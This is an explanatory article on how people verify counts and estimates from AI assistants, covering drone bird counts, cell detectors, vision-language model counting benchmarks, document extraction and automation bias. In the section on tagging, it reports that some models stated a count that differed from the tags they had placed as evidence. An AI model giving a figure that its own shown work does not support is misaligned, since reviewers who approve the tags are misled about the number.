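# How people check counts and estimates made by AI assistants

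## What it means to check a measurement made by an AI assistant

AI assistants now do a good deal of routine measuring, such as counting birds in aerial photographs and cells on microscope slides, estimating what share of a tissue sample is tumour, and reading figures out of documents. A person often has to confirm the result before anyone uses it. That check can range from a complete recount to a glance and a click, and the person's signature doesn't show how thorough it was.

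A study of bird counts shows most of what checking a measurement involves. *Drones count wildlife more accurately and precisely than humans* (Hodgson, Mott and colleagues, 2018) describes ten imitation seabird colonies that the researchers built from plastic duck decoys on a South Australian beach, with between 463 and 1,017 birds in each. Experienced ecologists counted the colonies from 37.5 metres away with binoculars, telescopes and hand-held clickers. Other people, only one of whom had ever counted a colony in the field, counted the same decoys in drone photographs. A computer program also counted the birds in the photographs, after a person had outlined a tenth of the birds in each one to train it. The ecologists' counts were significantly too low. People's counts from the photographs had between 43% and 96% less error, depending on how high the drone flew, and the program's totals did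 not differ significantly from those counts.

### Counts, estimates and the true number

A *count* is a whole number of distinct things, such as the decoys in one colony. An *estimate* is a quantity judged on a continuous scale, such as the percentage of cells on a slide that are tumour cells. Both are measurements. The international vocabulary of metrology (JCGM, 2012) allows the number of entities to be treated as a base quantity, like length and mass, with the number one as its unit. The *assistant* is the AI system that produces or checks the figure, whether a specialised detector or a general language model. The *reviewer* is the person who checks the figure and may accept, change or reject it.

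*Ground truth* is the correct value against which people score a figure. Hodgson and colleagues knew it for their decoys because they marked each one's place with a wooden skewer and counted the skewers they pulled out. Hodgson explained in the University of Adelaide's *#EpicDuckChallenge shows we can count on drones* that with real animals, "we could never be sure of the real number of individuals present". Studies of counting software on live animals therefore tend to use a careful human count as ground truth, so any errors in that count become part of the ground truth.

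Errors come in two kinds, and a check can be good at finding one while being useless against the other. Suppose four people count a colony of 500 birds and get 440, 450, 450 and 460. Their average is 450. The *systematic error* is the distance from that average to the truth, here 50 birds too few. The *random error* is the scatter of the single counts around their own average, here no more than 10 birds either way. The two add up neatly once squared:

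mean squared error = (systematic error)² + variance of the counts

For the four counts that is 2,550 = 2,500 + 50, so nearly all of the error is systematic. Hodgson and colleagues analysed the two parts separately, calling them bias and variability, and based their accuracy percentages on the square root of their sum.

Averaging more counts of the same kind reduces the random error but not the systematic error. If a hundred more observers counted from the same obstructed view, their average would settle more firmly on 450. A reviewer who stood beside them and counted 455 would report in good faith that the figure was about right. Agreement between two counts is evidence that the random error is small, but it is evidence that the figure is accurate only if the counts don't share a source of error.

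Software also makes systematic errors, which can be too high or too low. *Can drones count gulls?* compares two semi-automated ways of counting gulls in drone images with a manual count of the same images. One method counted too few gulls in 10 of 13 subcolonies, and the other counted too many in 11 of 14. After a person edited the results, the rank correlation with the manual count rose from 0.93 to 0.97 for the first method and from 0.96 to 0.99 for the second. The editing probably helped, but the correlation is weak evidence of that, because a method that missed exactly a tenth of the birds in every subcolony would still rank the subcolonies perfectly.

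### Why a bare number is hard to check

Suppose an assistant counts the birds in a photograph of a colony and returns only the number 430. A reviewer can reject an absurd count, such as 43 for a beach plainly covered in birds, but cannot tell from the number alone whether the correct count is 430 or 470. The only way to confirm the assistant's count is to count the birds again, which means the assistant has saved no work.

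Hodgson and colleagues found that a person can mark birds in a photograph at 72 a minute or more, so recounting their largest colony would take up to 14 minutes. That is manageable for ten colonies. *A unified three-branch deep learning framework for automated detection and counting* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses images from a 2023 survey of antelope in South Sudan that produced about 330,000 photographs, too many for anyone to recount just to confirm a total.

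When each counted item in a photograph is marked, anyone who has the photograph and the marks can go back over the count. The people who counted decoys in photographs worked through a grid square by square, marking each bird, and the software added up the marks. Hodgson and colleagues point out that even the photograph alone is a permanent record that can be checked for errors and recounted, whereas an observer on the beach leaves only a number.

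Marks make it much easier to find things that the assistant wrongly included, but they help less with things that it left out. A reviewer can check a mark by looking at one known spot and deciding whether there is a bird there. Finding an unmarked bird requires searching everything between the marks, which is most of the work of counting again.

Correct marks do not guarantee a correct total either, because a count also needs a rule for what to include. In the South Sudan survey, the cameras fired every two seconds, so successive photographs could overlap and show the same antelope twice. The official count included only animals inside a strip bounded by two rods on the aircraft's wing struts. A reviewer who checked the software's boxes one photograph at a time could find a real antelope in every box and still approve a total that is too high. Xu and colleagues built software to remove the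 duplicates. They note that few studies acknowledge the problem, and that most of those correct for it by hand.

How a reviewer can check a count also depends on the form of the output. The detector in that framework draws a box around each animal, and a reviewer can say whether any given box holds an antelope. It separately produces a density map, a grid of fractional values that add up to a total that need not be a whole number. That total has no list of animals behind it, so checking it is more like checking an estimate. Estimates usually lack such a list too. If an assistant judges that 60% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells, a reviewer has no individual classifications to check unless a person or program has classified the cells one by one.

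Medicine may show the same divide. Sánchez (2026) reviews trials of diagnostic AI in *Augmentation or erosion?* and observes that assistance improved detection in mammography and colonoscopy, where the system points at a region and the doctor can look at it. Assistance did not measurably help in the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, where the system gives a conclusion and checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. Sánchez suggests that this difference in checking explains the results, but calls the explanation a hypothesis because none of the trials tested it. It fits an earlier finding cited in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti's (2025) review of 35 studies, that the harder it is to verify that a system is working correctly, the more likely people are to trust it when they shouldn't.

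### Who measures first

A "human check" can mean two arrangements. In the more common one, the assistant measures and a person reviews the result. In the gull counts, for example, software produced a result and a person edited it. Because the reviewer sees the figure first, their own judgement can shift towards it. Researchers measure this shift as the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from their initial estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

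In the other arrangement, the person measures and the assistant checks. Aerial surveys in Africa already collect what this requires. An observer in the rear seat spots a herd, estimates its size and then photographs it for later validation. If a program counts the animals in that photograph, it is checking the observer's estimate. The program's count can't have influenced that estimate, because the observer made it first. In *independent verification*, two people or systems each produce a figure without seeing the other's, and the figures are compared only afterwards.

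When the software gives its result matters more than whether its role is to measure or to check. In colonoscopy, the doctor looks for growths and the software provides a second check, but it flags suspected growths during the examination. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors with such a system found adenomas, which are growths that can turn cancerous, in 54.8% of patients, against 40.4% without it. That is a large gain, but there is no record of what the doctors would have found on their own in the patients they examined with the software.

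When a person reviews an assistant's figure, an error usually starts with the assistant and survives because the reviewer accepts it. When the assistant reads second, the error starts with the person, and a disagreement between the two figures signals a possible error. Somebody then has to decide which figure is right. If the person who made the first count decides while looking at the assistant's output, they become a reviewer and face the same difficulties as any other reviewer.

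### Automation bias

Aviation research gave these difficulties the name *automation bias*. By the 1990s flight computers had taken over navigation, fuel planning and much of fault detection, and psychologists worried that crews were checking less for themselves. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) described automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", that is, as a shortcut in place of looking. It cited pilots' own reports, flight simulations and experiments with students. *Automation bias*, a simulator study in which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots trained on screen-based instruments, used the same definition. Later writers, including Romeo and Conti, use the term in a sense more useful for checking a count, to mean the tendency behind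 the errors: accepting an automated output instead of examining the evidence oneself.

The bias takes two forms. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong output, as when the assistant marks a pale rock as a bird and the reviewer lets the mark stand. An *omission error* is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when the assistant misses a bird in the shade of a bush and the reviewer misses it too.

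*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that produced both. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to stay on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always right.

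On the six silent events, students without the aid responded correctly 97% of the time, compared with 65% for students with it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Students without the aid received no instructions, so there is no comparable figure for them. Asked afterwards, the aided students estimated the aid's reliability at a little over 80%, below its actual 94%, so blind faith doesn't explain why they went along with it.

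Yet over all 100 events the aided students did better, with 88.67% correct against 83.68%. Relying on a good aid improves accuracy on average, but it leads to more errors in the cases where the aid fails, which are the cases a reviewer is there to catch.

Unlike the students, a reviewer checking a photograph doesn't have to attend to a joystick, so the effect may not be the same size. But the omission effect also appears when people read images. Sánchez cites a study in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at examinations with and without an AI system's prompts. On cancers that the system had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and used a set of cases deliberately chosen to include many errors, and Sánchez treats it only as a signal.

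*Over-reliance* means following the assistant where it is wrong. *Under-reliance* means rejecting it where it is right, as when a reviewer deletes correct marks or throws out a sound count because a machine made it. Romeo and Conti describe the two as opposite failures to match trust to what the system can do, and the older literature on automation calls them misuse and disuse. A reviewer who rejects everything avoids over-reliance but gets no benefit from the assistant.

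### An example: 470 birds

Methods of checking are easier to compare on one fixed set of numbers. These are invented, and come from no survey.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Birds in one aerial photograph (ground truth) | 470 |
| Birds that the reviewer marks, working alone | 380 |
| Birds that the assistant marks | 430 |
| Birds that both of them mark | 350 |
| Marks on anything other than a bird | none |
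| Photographs in the whole batch | 1,000 |
| Share of the batch in which the assistant's figure is seriously wrong | 5% |

In this example, every mark sits on a real bird and neither counter marks the same bird twice, so both can err only by leaving birds out. On a real beach, a counter might also mistake rocks or driftwood for birds. The assistant has found more birds than the reviewer, but the reviewer has marked some that the assistant missed. "Seriously wrong" means wrong by enough that the people running the survey would want the figure corrected before they used it.

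We know the figure of 470 only because the example is invented. In a real survey, the reviewer would have only the photograph and perhaps the two sets of marks. For the whole batch, the reviewer would have 1,000 figures from the assistant, most of them sound, with no label on the ones that are not.

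## How AI assistants count and estimate, and the errors they make

The assistant's count of 430 birds could come from several different processes. A detector might have marked 430 birds one by one, or a program might have added up a density map. A general chatbot might have given a number from the photograph without marking any birds. If somebody had already counted the colony, a language model might have copied the figure from a survey report. A reviewer who knows which process produced the count knows what can be checked and which mistakes to expect.

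### Detectors that mark each object

People train a detector on images in which they have outlined the objects by hand. The detector then marks whatever resembles those objects in a new image, and the count is the number of marks.

*NN-assisted image analysis for quantifying intracellular Trypanosoma cruzi infection* (Iolster, Vilchez Larrea and Alonso, 2026) describes a counter of this kind for the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Laboratories that test drugs against the parasite need to know what percentage of the cells in a dish are infected and how many parasites each cell holds. The team started with Cellpose-SAM, a general program for outlining cells, and corrected its output by hand over several rounds until they had one detector for cell nuclei and another for parasites. A short piece of code then assigns each parasite to the cell with the nearest nucleus. The software takes about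 two seconds per image and saves a picture of the outlines and assignments, so a reviewer can see which cell each parasite was assigned to.

A detector can miss objects and mark things that aren't there. *Recall* is the share of real objects it finds, and *precision* is the share of its marks that are right. Compared with a person's marks, the parasite detector had a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 0.86. At about those rates, a detector would miss 113 parasites in an image with 1,000 and make 144 false marks. Its count would be about 1,031, only 3% too high, despite more than 250 errors.

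*NumBench* (2026) tests whether image generators draw the number of objects that a user asks for, and it uses detectors to count them. It reports that recall falls as objects get smaller and more crowded. It combines several detectors, and replacing them with any single one changed the overall precision score by at least 0.10, so a measured count depends partly on the choice of detector.

Duplicates often occur because the marks don't match the thing being counted. An early version of the parasite detector sometimes put two marks on one parasite, one on its nucleus and one on a second clump of DNA beside it. Iolster and colleagues retrained it until each pair got a single mark. People also need rules for what counts as one object. The people who checked NumBench's images counted merged objects separately if they could tell the bodies apart, and counted an object cut off by the edge only if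 it was still clearly distinct. Someone with a different rule would get a different count from the same picture without misjudging any object.

Flaws in an image can also cause errors. Tanabe, Schlenk and colleagues (2025), in *Using digital pathology to standardize and automate histological evaluations of environmental samples*, list folded tissue, air bubbles, blurred areas, uneven staining and badly joined image tiles among the flaws that cause software to misread microscope slides. A bad batch of stain affects every slide a laboratory treats with it, so the resulting errors tend to be in the same direction.

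### Programs that add up a density map

A density program doesn't have to decide where one bird ends and the next begins. To train it, people put a dot on each object, and software spreads each dot into a small blob whose values add up to one. The program learns to predict those blobs from the image. Its count for a new image is the sum of the predicted values *D* over all pixels:

count = Σ *D*(*x*, *y*)

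A bird that covers 200 pixels might contribute 0.005 at each of them. The reviewer gets a heat map instead of a list of birds, and can see, for example, that the program has counted 12 birds on a bare patch of sand.

Errors in different parts of the image can cancel. Suppose the four quarters of the photograph hold 200, 150, 80 and 40 birds, and the density map gives 170, 150, 95 and 55. Both sets add up to 470, so the total is right. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of counting methods, describes a measure that reveals these errors by dividing the image into a grid and adding up the absolute error in each region. Here that gives 30 + 0 + 15 + 15 = 60 birds. Errors can still cancel inside one quarter, so a finer grid can reveal more of them. A reviewer who counts one crowded quarter by hand can therefore find errors that don't show in the total.

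### Vision-language models that state a number

A *vision-language model* is a general-purpose model that takes images and text as input and produces text. When asked how many birds are in a photograph, it generates the number the same way it generates any other word. Unless the user asks for more, a reviewer can only check the number against the photograph.

An AI model can miscount objects even when all of them are visible. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model to count black stones on pictures of Go boards, but only up to 49. Its language component had separately learned to count up to 99 characters in text. The model was always right on boards with up to 49 stones and always wrong on boards with 50 or more. Yet a simple classifier applied to the model's internal representation of the image recovered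 the exact number of stones up to 120, which shows that the model had the information but failed to turn it into a number. Pang and colleagues found much the same pattern in Qwen3-VL-32B, a full-sized public model, although its internal representation was less clean.

Two benchmarks measure how well recent models count. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on photographs. *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) used 2,480 questions of 20 types, including one set about images densely filled with computer-drawn symbols. The table gives the share of answers that were exactly right.

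| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of 2–10 objects (Jia and colleagues) | 58.9% (Grok 4.5) | 92.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Photographs of 8–80 objects (Jia and colleagues) | 11.0% (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 52.0% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| Dense drawn symbols (Deng and colleagues) | 0% (several models) | 49.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Exact scoring treats 469 and 43 as equally wrong answers for a colony of 470 birds, so benchmarks also report the average size of the error, or the share of answers within some tolerance. *Count Anything* (2026) recommends also dividing the error by the true count, because an error of 10 is serious with 20 objects and minor with 200. On the dense-symbol images, Gemini 3.1 Pro was within 5% of the true count 79% of the time, and its average error was about 10 symbols.

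That is a large improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, which got none of the same images exactly right and came within 5% on only 6% of them. In *UNICBench* (March 2026), only three models came within 20% of the true count on more than half of the images, though some models ran with their reasoning turned down. General models also no longer trail specialised software as a rule. In *Count Anything at Any Granularity* (2026), GPT-5 had a lower overall error than four dedicated counting programs.

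The current scores may also understate what the models can do. Jia and colleagues ran their models at low reasoning effort, and Deng and colleagues found that letting the Qwen3.5 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 10.6 to 15.4 percentage points. Still, the strongest models in the photograph test gave the exact count only about 20% of the time when there were 61 to 80 objects. All nine models mostly counted too few when there were more objects than they could count reliably.

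A model that counts crowded objects well can still fail to recognize when there are none. Deng and colleagues also asked models about things that were not in the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on dense symbols, correctly answered zero only 55.2% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. In an aerial survey where most photographs are empty, errors like these could add more false animals than the model misses in the herds. One Qwen3.5 model's accuracy fell from 90.7% on ordinary objects to 65.0% on partly hidden ones and 60.4% on small ones. When the question was about real fruit and the picture also held plastic fruit, GPT-5.5 was right 76% of the time.

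### Expected numbers in place of observed ones

When AI assistants count things in a picture, they sometimes give the number an object usually has instead of the number shown. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair had one normal picture and one with an altered count, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. When the models were wrong about an altered picture, 77% of their answers were the normal number for that animal or object. If they had only been bad at counting, their wrong answers would have been spread more widely over other numbers.

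Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. On a normal picture, a model that counts and a model that recalls the usual number give the same answer, so good results on ordinary items are no evidence that a model will count unusual ones correctly. Models gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of cases where something had been removed, compared with 22% to 36% where something had been added. This is a problem for inspection work, where people often count to find out whether something is missing.

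Most of these tests had reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four of the models raised accuracy on the altered pictures by only 3.8 points, and warning all sixteen that some images had unrealistic counts raised it by 4.3 points. In 2025, *Vision Language Models are Biased*, by Vo, Dang and colleagues, reported average accuracy of 17% on similar questions, such as one about an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe. The two sets of pictures differ, so the gap between 17% and 49.5% doesn't measure progress, but models newer than those of 2025 clearly still make the same kind of error.

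### Asking the model to mark what it counts

A user can ask a vision-language model to mark each object it counts, so that a reviewer can check the marks against the picture. Jia and colleagues gave their models a tool that draws a numbered tag at any point in the picture, then compared the tags with the true positions of the objects. In one photograph of 25 apples, the model placed 24 tags, each on a different apple, and answered 24. A reviewer could see from the tags which apple the model had missed, but could not have learned this from the answer alone.

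In crowded photographs, the models that could place tags precisely erred mostly by missing objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 28.7 of every 100 objects and double-counted 1.8.

Tagging rarely made the count more accurate. It clearly improved accuracy for one of the nine models on photographs of up to ten objects, and for none on crowded photographs. Asking a model to look for untagged objects could also reduce accuracy. When the researchers removed that instruction, the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 39.9% to 45.5%. With the instruction, the model sometimes stated a higher number without adding any tags.

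The tags are evidence for the count only if the count comes from them. To test this, the researchers secretly removed a correct tag partway through. Gemini 3.7 Flash put a tag back on the missing object 84% of the time, and its final answer usually matched the tags in view. But Grok 4.5's stated number equalled its number of tags in only 37% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5's in 51%. Across the models, when the stated number differed from the tag count, the stated number was usually closer to the truth. A mismatch therefore doesn't mean that the answer got worse, but a reviewer could approve every tag and still not have checked the number. Reviewers should first compare the stated number with the tag count, which takes a few seconds.

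### Reading a figure from a document

When the figure already exists in a document, the assistant has to find the right one and copy it. Early language models were inconsistent at this, but copying has become very reliable. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a project that collects published results automatically, had several models copy tables from ten research papers. With one dataset excluded, the models' values differed by more than rounding in 30 of 16,298 comparisons. Because the project compared the models with each other, it could not detect a misreading that all of them shared.

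AI assistants can also get a number wrong by taking it from the wrong place in a document. In *GDP.pdf*, Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) asked models 100 questions that professionals had written about real documents. The most common error was reading the wrong cell, row or column. One question asked how the cost of a benefits plan changes when an employee adds a dependant. One model used the wrong band for years of service, and another chose the right band but reported numbers that were not in it. Models also took values from the neighbouring column in financial filings, gave defined terms their everyday meaning in insurance policies, and quoted sections of property documents that a later amendment had replaced.

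The best model passed 30.7% of the questions in July 2026. Surge AI, the data company that built the test, kept only questions that at least two leading models had already failed, so the score doesn't show how often assistants fail on ordinary documents. The types of error are more informative than the score. For example, when an assistant gives a number from the wrong year, a reviewer who searches the document for that number will find it and may take that as confirmation.

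Layout causes many of these mistakes. *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction Using The SciEx Framework* (2025) attributes values that end up under the wrong label to merged cells and nested headings, and values that nobody can read with certainty to poor scans. In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 ways of converting document pages into text and tables. Specialised software scored highest, with 90.1 out of 100, and the best general vision model scored 85.7. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells such software. They point out that older scores, which measure how similar two texts are, hardly change when one digit on a long page is wrong, so a high score is weak evidence that the numbers are right.

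Small error rates add up over a document. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) includes a task in which models report seven facts about a data table, such as its number of rows. GPT-5 got 95.6% of the facts right, but it got all seven right for only 76% of tables, close to the 73% (0.956⁷) expected if errors were independent. A reviewer told that the assistant is "96% accurate" would still find an error in about one table in four.

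A reviewer can best check a copied figure against the passage it came from. *Scope3Trace* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) extracts greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and attaches the source text to every value. A fixed rule then checks that the value occurs in that text. This catches invented numbers but would not catch last year's emissions entered as this year's, so the reviewer still has to read the row and column headings.

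### Running code to compute a figure

If nobody has published the total, the assistant has to calculate it. Language models do this poorly when they work directly from a table. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026) tested them on financial spreadsheets and found about 89% accuracy on simple lookups but about 20% on complex aggregations. It recommends leaving the calculation to ordinary software. Many assistants can write and run a short program to do the arithmetic, and anyone can then read the program and run it again.

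The remaining errors are in what the program counts. Suppose a spreadsheet lists the number of birds in each of 1,000 photographs and ends with a row for the total. A program that adds up the whole column will include that row and report twice as many birds as there are. Running it again will give the same wrong answer, so a reviewer has to check which rows the program added.

Fixed code at least behaves the same way every time, so Zheng and colleagues use rules for unit conversion and number parsing. When they instead let several language models discuss the values freely, the models repeatedly replaced correct values with wrong ones.

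### Measuring agreement with a manual count

Researchers who compare an assistant's figures with a person's start by subtracting the manual figure from the automated one for each image *i*:

*dᵢ* = automated*ᵢ* − manual*ᵢ*

The *mean difference* is the average of these values. It shows whether the software runs high or low overall. The *limits of agreement* show how far apart the two methods can be on a single image:

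limits = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between the limits. Statisticians call this a Bland–Altman analysis.

Iolster and colleagues compared the software's figure for the percentage of infected cells with the manual one in 59 images that they had not used for training. The software's figure was on average 9.4 percentage points higher, with limits from −26.9 to 45.7. For a single image, the software might report anywhere from 27 points less to 46 points more than a person would. When the researchers grouped the cells by experimental condition instead of by image, the mean difference fell to 1.5 points and the limits narrowed to −14.4 and 17.3.

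The researchers attribute the improvement to the larger number of cells in each group, which explains the narrower limits. A disagreement about one cell moves the percentage by 50 points in an image with two cells, but by only one point in a group of 100. But a bigger sample can't by itself reduce an average error. The mean difference probably fell because grouping changed how much each image counted. In the per-image analysis, a nearly empty image counts as much as a full one, and the largest disagreements were in images with only one or two cells. Pooling the cells gave those images very little weight.

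So both results are correct, and which one a reviewer needs depends on what they are checking. Reviewers can expect large disagreements when they check single images, and smaller but still substantial ones when they compare experimental conditions. In such a comparison, where a person finds 40% of cells infected, the software could plausibly report from about 26% to 57%.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the rule that assigns each parasite to the cell with the nearest nucleus. If ten parasites are clustered in one large cell and three of them are closer to a neighbouring cell's nucleus, the rule assigns those three to the neighbour. The count of parasites is still ten, but the count of infected cells rises from one to two. Iolster and colleagues saw this pattern in their results, where the software found more than twice as many cells with exactly one parasite as the manual count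 did. A reviewer could confirm every parasite outline in the saved pictures and still miss the error, because it is in how the parasites are assigned to cells.

The totals for parasites were much closer, at 3,927 for the software and 4,128 for the manual count, a difference of about 5%. Two human operators differed from each other by 9%. The smaller gap does not show that the software is as good as a person, because the operator who made the manual count had also trained the software. Software trained by one person should agree with that person, even where the person is wrong.

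The researchers also checked both counts against a more independent reference, a second stain that sticks specifically to the parasite and that the software did not use. The software found 80% of the parasites shown by that stain, and the person counting by hand found 87%. In images of uninfected cells, where every parasite mark is false, the manual count had more false marks than the software for two of the cell types. Limits of agreement therefore show how far two imperfect methods differ, but not which is closer to the truth.

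### Errors in one image and errors in the total

Many surveys need only a total. As in an average, random errors partly cancel in it and systematic errors don't. If each of *N* counts has an average error *b* and independent random errors with standard deviation *s*, then:

systematic error of the total = *N* × *b*

typical random error of the total = √*N* × *s*

Suppose the assistant's counts for the 1,000 photographs are 5 birds too low on average, with a random scatter of 20 birds. In a single photograph, the scatter would hide the shortfall. In the total, the scatter grows only to about 630 birds, while the shortfall grows to 5,000. The same shortfall could come from the 5% of photographs with serious errors, if each of those 50 counts were 100 birds too low and the rest were right on average.

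The square root applies only if the errors are independent. Photographs from the same flight share the same light and camera, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.01 between the errors of any two photographs, the random error of the total would be about 2,100 birds instead of 630. Someone comparing a few photographs side by side would not be able to see a correlation that small.

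The most common error in these tests is undercounting crowded scenes, and these undercounts add up across photographs. A reviewer who finds each count "about right" may be correct about every photograph and still approve a total that is thousands of birds short. To measure the average error, reviewers need to carefully recount a random sample of the photographs, and they can then use the recounts to correct the total.

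## How the assistant's figure shifts the reviewer's own estimate

Suppose the reviewer counts the colony alone and marks 380 birds, then learns that the assistant counted 430, and settles on a final figure of 405. The two counts were 50 birds apart, and the reviewer moved 25 of them. The weight of advice is that movement as a share of the distance:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (405 − 380) / (430 − 380) = 0.5

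A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the assistant's figure, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. The weight is negative if the reviewer moves away from the advice and greater than 1 if they overshoot it. It is undefined when the reviewer's first count already matches the assistant's, because the formula would divide by zero.

Psychologists first used the measure to study how people take advice from each other. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, cites research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average. It also cites an average weight of about 0.45 for advice from algorithms, and 0.54 for general practitioners who used an algorithm to judge cancer risk.

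Two reviewers can both have an average weight of 0.5 but have very different habits. One might always move halfway to the assistant's figure, while the other copies it half the time and ignores it otherwise. In the batch of 1,000 photographs, where 50 of the assistant's figures are seriously wrong, the first reviewer would reduce all 50 errors and the second would leave about 25 of them unchanged.

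### When moving is the right thing to do

A reviewer can be right to move their estimate towards the assistant's. If the assistant counts more precisely, ignoring its figure would discard good information. How far the reviewer should move depends on how large each one's errors usually are.

Assume for now that neither of them counts too high or too low on average, and that their errors are independent. Let *σᵣ* be the standard deviation of the reviewer's errors and *σₐ* that of the assistant's. If the final figure gives weight *w* to the assistant and 1 − *w* to the reviewer's own count, then:

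variance of the final error = (1 − *w*)² × *σᵣ*² + *w*² × *σₐ*²

The variance is smallest when the weight on the assistant equals the reviewer's variance divided by the sum of both variances:

best *w* = *σᵣ*² / (*σᵣ*² + *σₐ*²)

If the reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 60 birds and the assistant's 30, the best weight for the assistant's figure is 3,600 / (3,600 + 900) = 0.8. The final figure then has a standard deviation of about 27 birds, so including the reviewer's less precise count improves slightly on the assistant's figure alone. If the reviewer moved only 30% of the way toward the assistant's figure, the standard deviation would be 43 birds. If both were equally precise, the best weight would be 0.5.

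Now suppose that the assistant also has a systematic error, and counts 40 birds too low on average. If the reviewer's own counts have none, the systematic error of the final figure is:

systematic error of the final figure = *w* × systematic error of the assistant

A weight of 0.8 therefore carries 80% of the assistant's bias into the final figure. The table shows both effects, and its last column combines them as the square root of the mean squared error.

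| Weight on the assistant | Random error (birds) | Systematic error (birds) | Combined error (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 43 | −12 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 34 | −20 | 39 |
| 0.8 | 27 | −32 | 42 |
| 1 | 30 | −40 | 50 |

With this bias, the best weight for the assistant's count falls from 0.8 to 0.59, because the square of the bias is added to the assistant's variance: 3,600 / (3,600 + 900 + 1,600). A reviewer who knew about the bias could do better than this by first adding 40 birds to the assistant's count. Usually nobody knows the bias, and a reviewer who has found the assistant's counts consistent may give them too much weight.

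The assistant's bias may leave the total for a batch 5,000 birds short. If reviewers' own counts are unbiased but they give the assistant's counts a weight of 0.8, they will reduce the shortfall by only 1,000 birds, even though they have improved the typical single count.

Independence matters as much as bias. A person and a detector may both overlook birds in the same patch of shade, which makes their errors correlated. If that correlation were 0.5 in the example with standard deviations of 60 and 30, the best weight on the assistant's figure would be 1, so the most accurate way to combine the two numbers would be to copy the assistant's.

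When both counts are too low, as in the colony of 470 birds, any compromise between them is also too low. A weight of 0.8 gives an estimate of 420. The two sets of marks together cover 460 birds, but the reviewer would have to compare the marks to discover that.

### The same number under two labels

People who estimate the size of a crowd rarely know how much their own estimates vary, let alone an algorithm's. To find out how people weigh advice without knowing this, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three online experiments with about 1,500 participants. Each participant guessed the number of people in ten photographs of crowds, which ranged from 15 to 5,000 people. They then saw advice and answered again, with their first answer still in view. The most accurate fifth of participants earned a bonus.

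Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images, and others read that it was the average guess of 5,000 other people. The researchers supplied the same number under both labels, so any difference in the response came from the label. Five of the photographs were hard, and the other five were enlarged corners of the hard ones with fewer people in them.

In the first experiment, the advice was always the correct count, and each participant saw only one label. Participants gave the advice 0.11 more weight on average when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and this gap was 0.04 wider for hard photographs. Under either label, they gave more weight to advice about hard photographs than about easy ones.

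In the second experiment every participant saw both labels, and the overall difference shrank to 0.07. The label made no clear difference on the easy photographs, so the extra trust in the algorithm came from the hard ones.

Relying more on the assistant when a photograph is hard to count makes sense if only the reviewer becomes less accurate. If the reviewer's standard deviation doubles to 120 birds while the assistant's stays at 30, the best weight for the assistant's figure rises from 0.8 to 0.94. But AI assistants also make larger errors in crowded images. If the assistant's standard deviation rose to 120 as well, the best weight would fall to 0.5. A reviewer's difficulty with a photograph therefore doesn't by itself suggest that the assistant counted it well.

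In the third experiment, the advice for half of the photographs was 100% too high, so a crowd of 1,000 came with a figure of 2,000. Participants gave the doubled figures less weight than the correct ones, by 0.11 when the advice was labelled as coming from other people and by a little over 0.14 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. They were somewhat harsher on an algorithm that seemed wrong, but the doubled figures could still distort their estimates. Someone whose first guess was exactly 1,000 and who gave the doubled figure a weight of only 0.3 would finish at 1,300.

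The reduction also seems to have come almost entirely from the easy photographs. In the regression that Bogert and colleagues report, correct advice had an advantage of 0.11 on easy photographs, and that advantage was about 0.15 lower on hard ones. Taken at face value, those coefficients mean participants gave a doubled figure roughly as much weight as a correct one when the crowd was large. That is plausible, since a person who can't tell 2,000 people from 4,000 has little basis for rejecting either number.

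These experiments are strong evidence about the effect of labels, because the researchers assigned the labels at random. The exact size of the weights is less certain. Bogert and colleagues' published formula uses absolute differences, which ignore direction. A person who saw 430 and moved away from it, from 380 to 355, would have a weight of −0.5 under the usual definition but +0.5 under theirs. The participants were online workers guessing from photographs, with little at stake if they were wrong.

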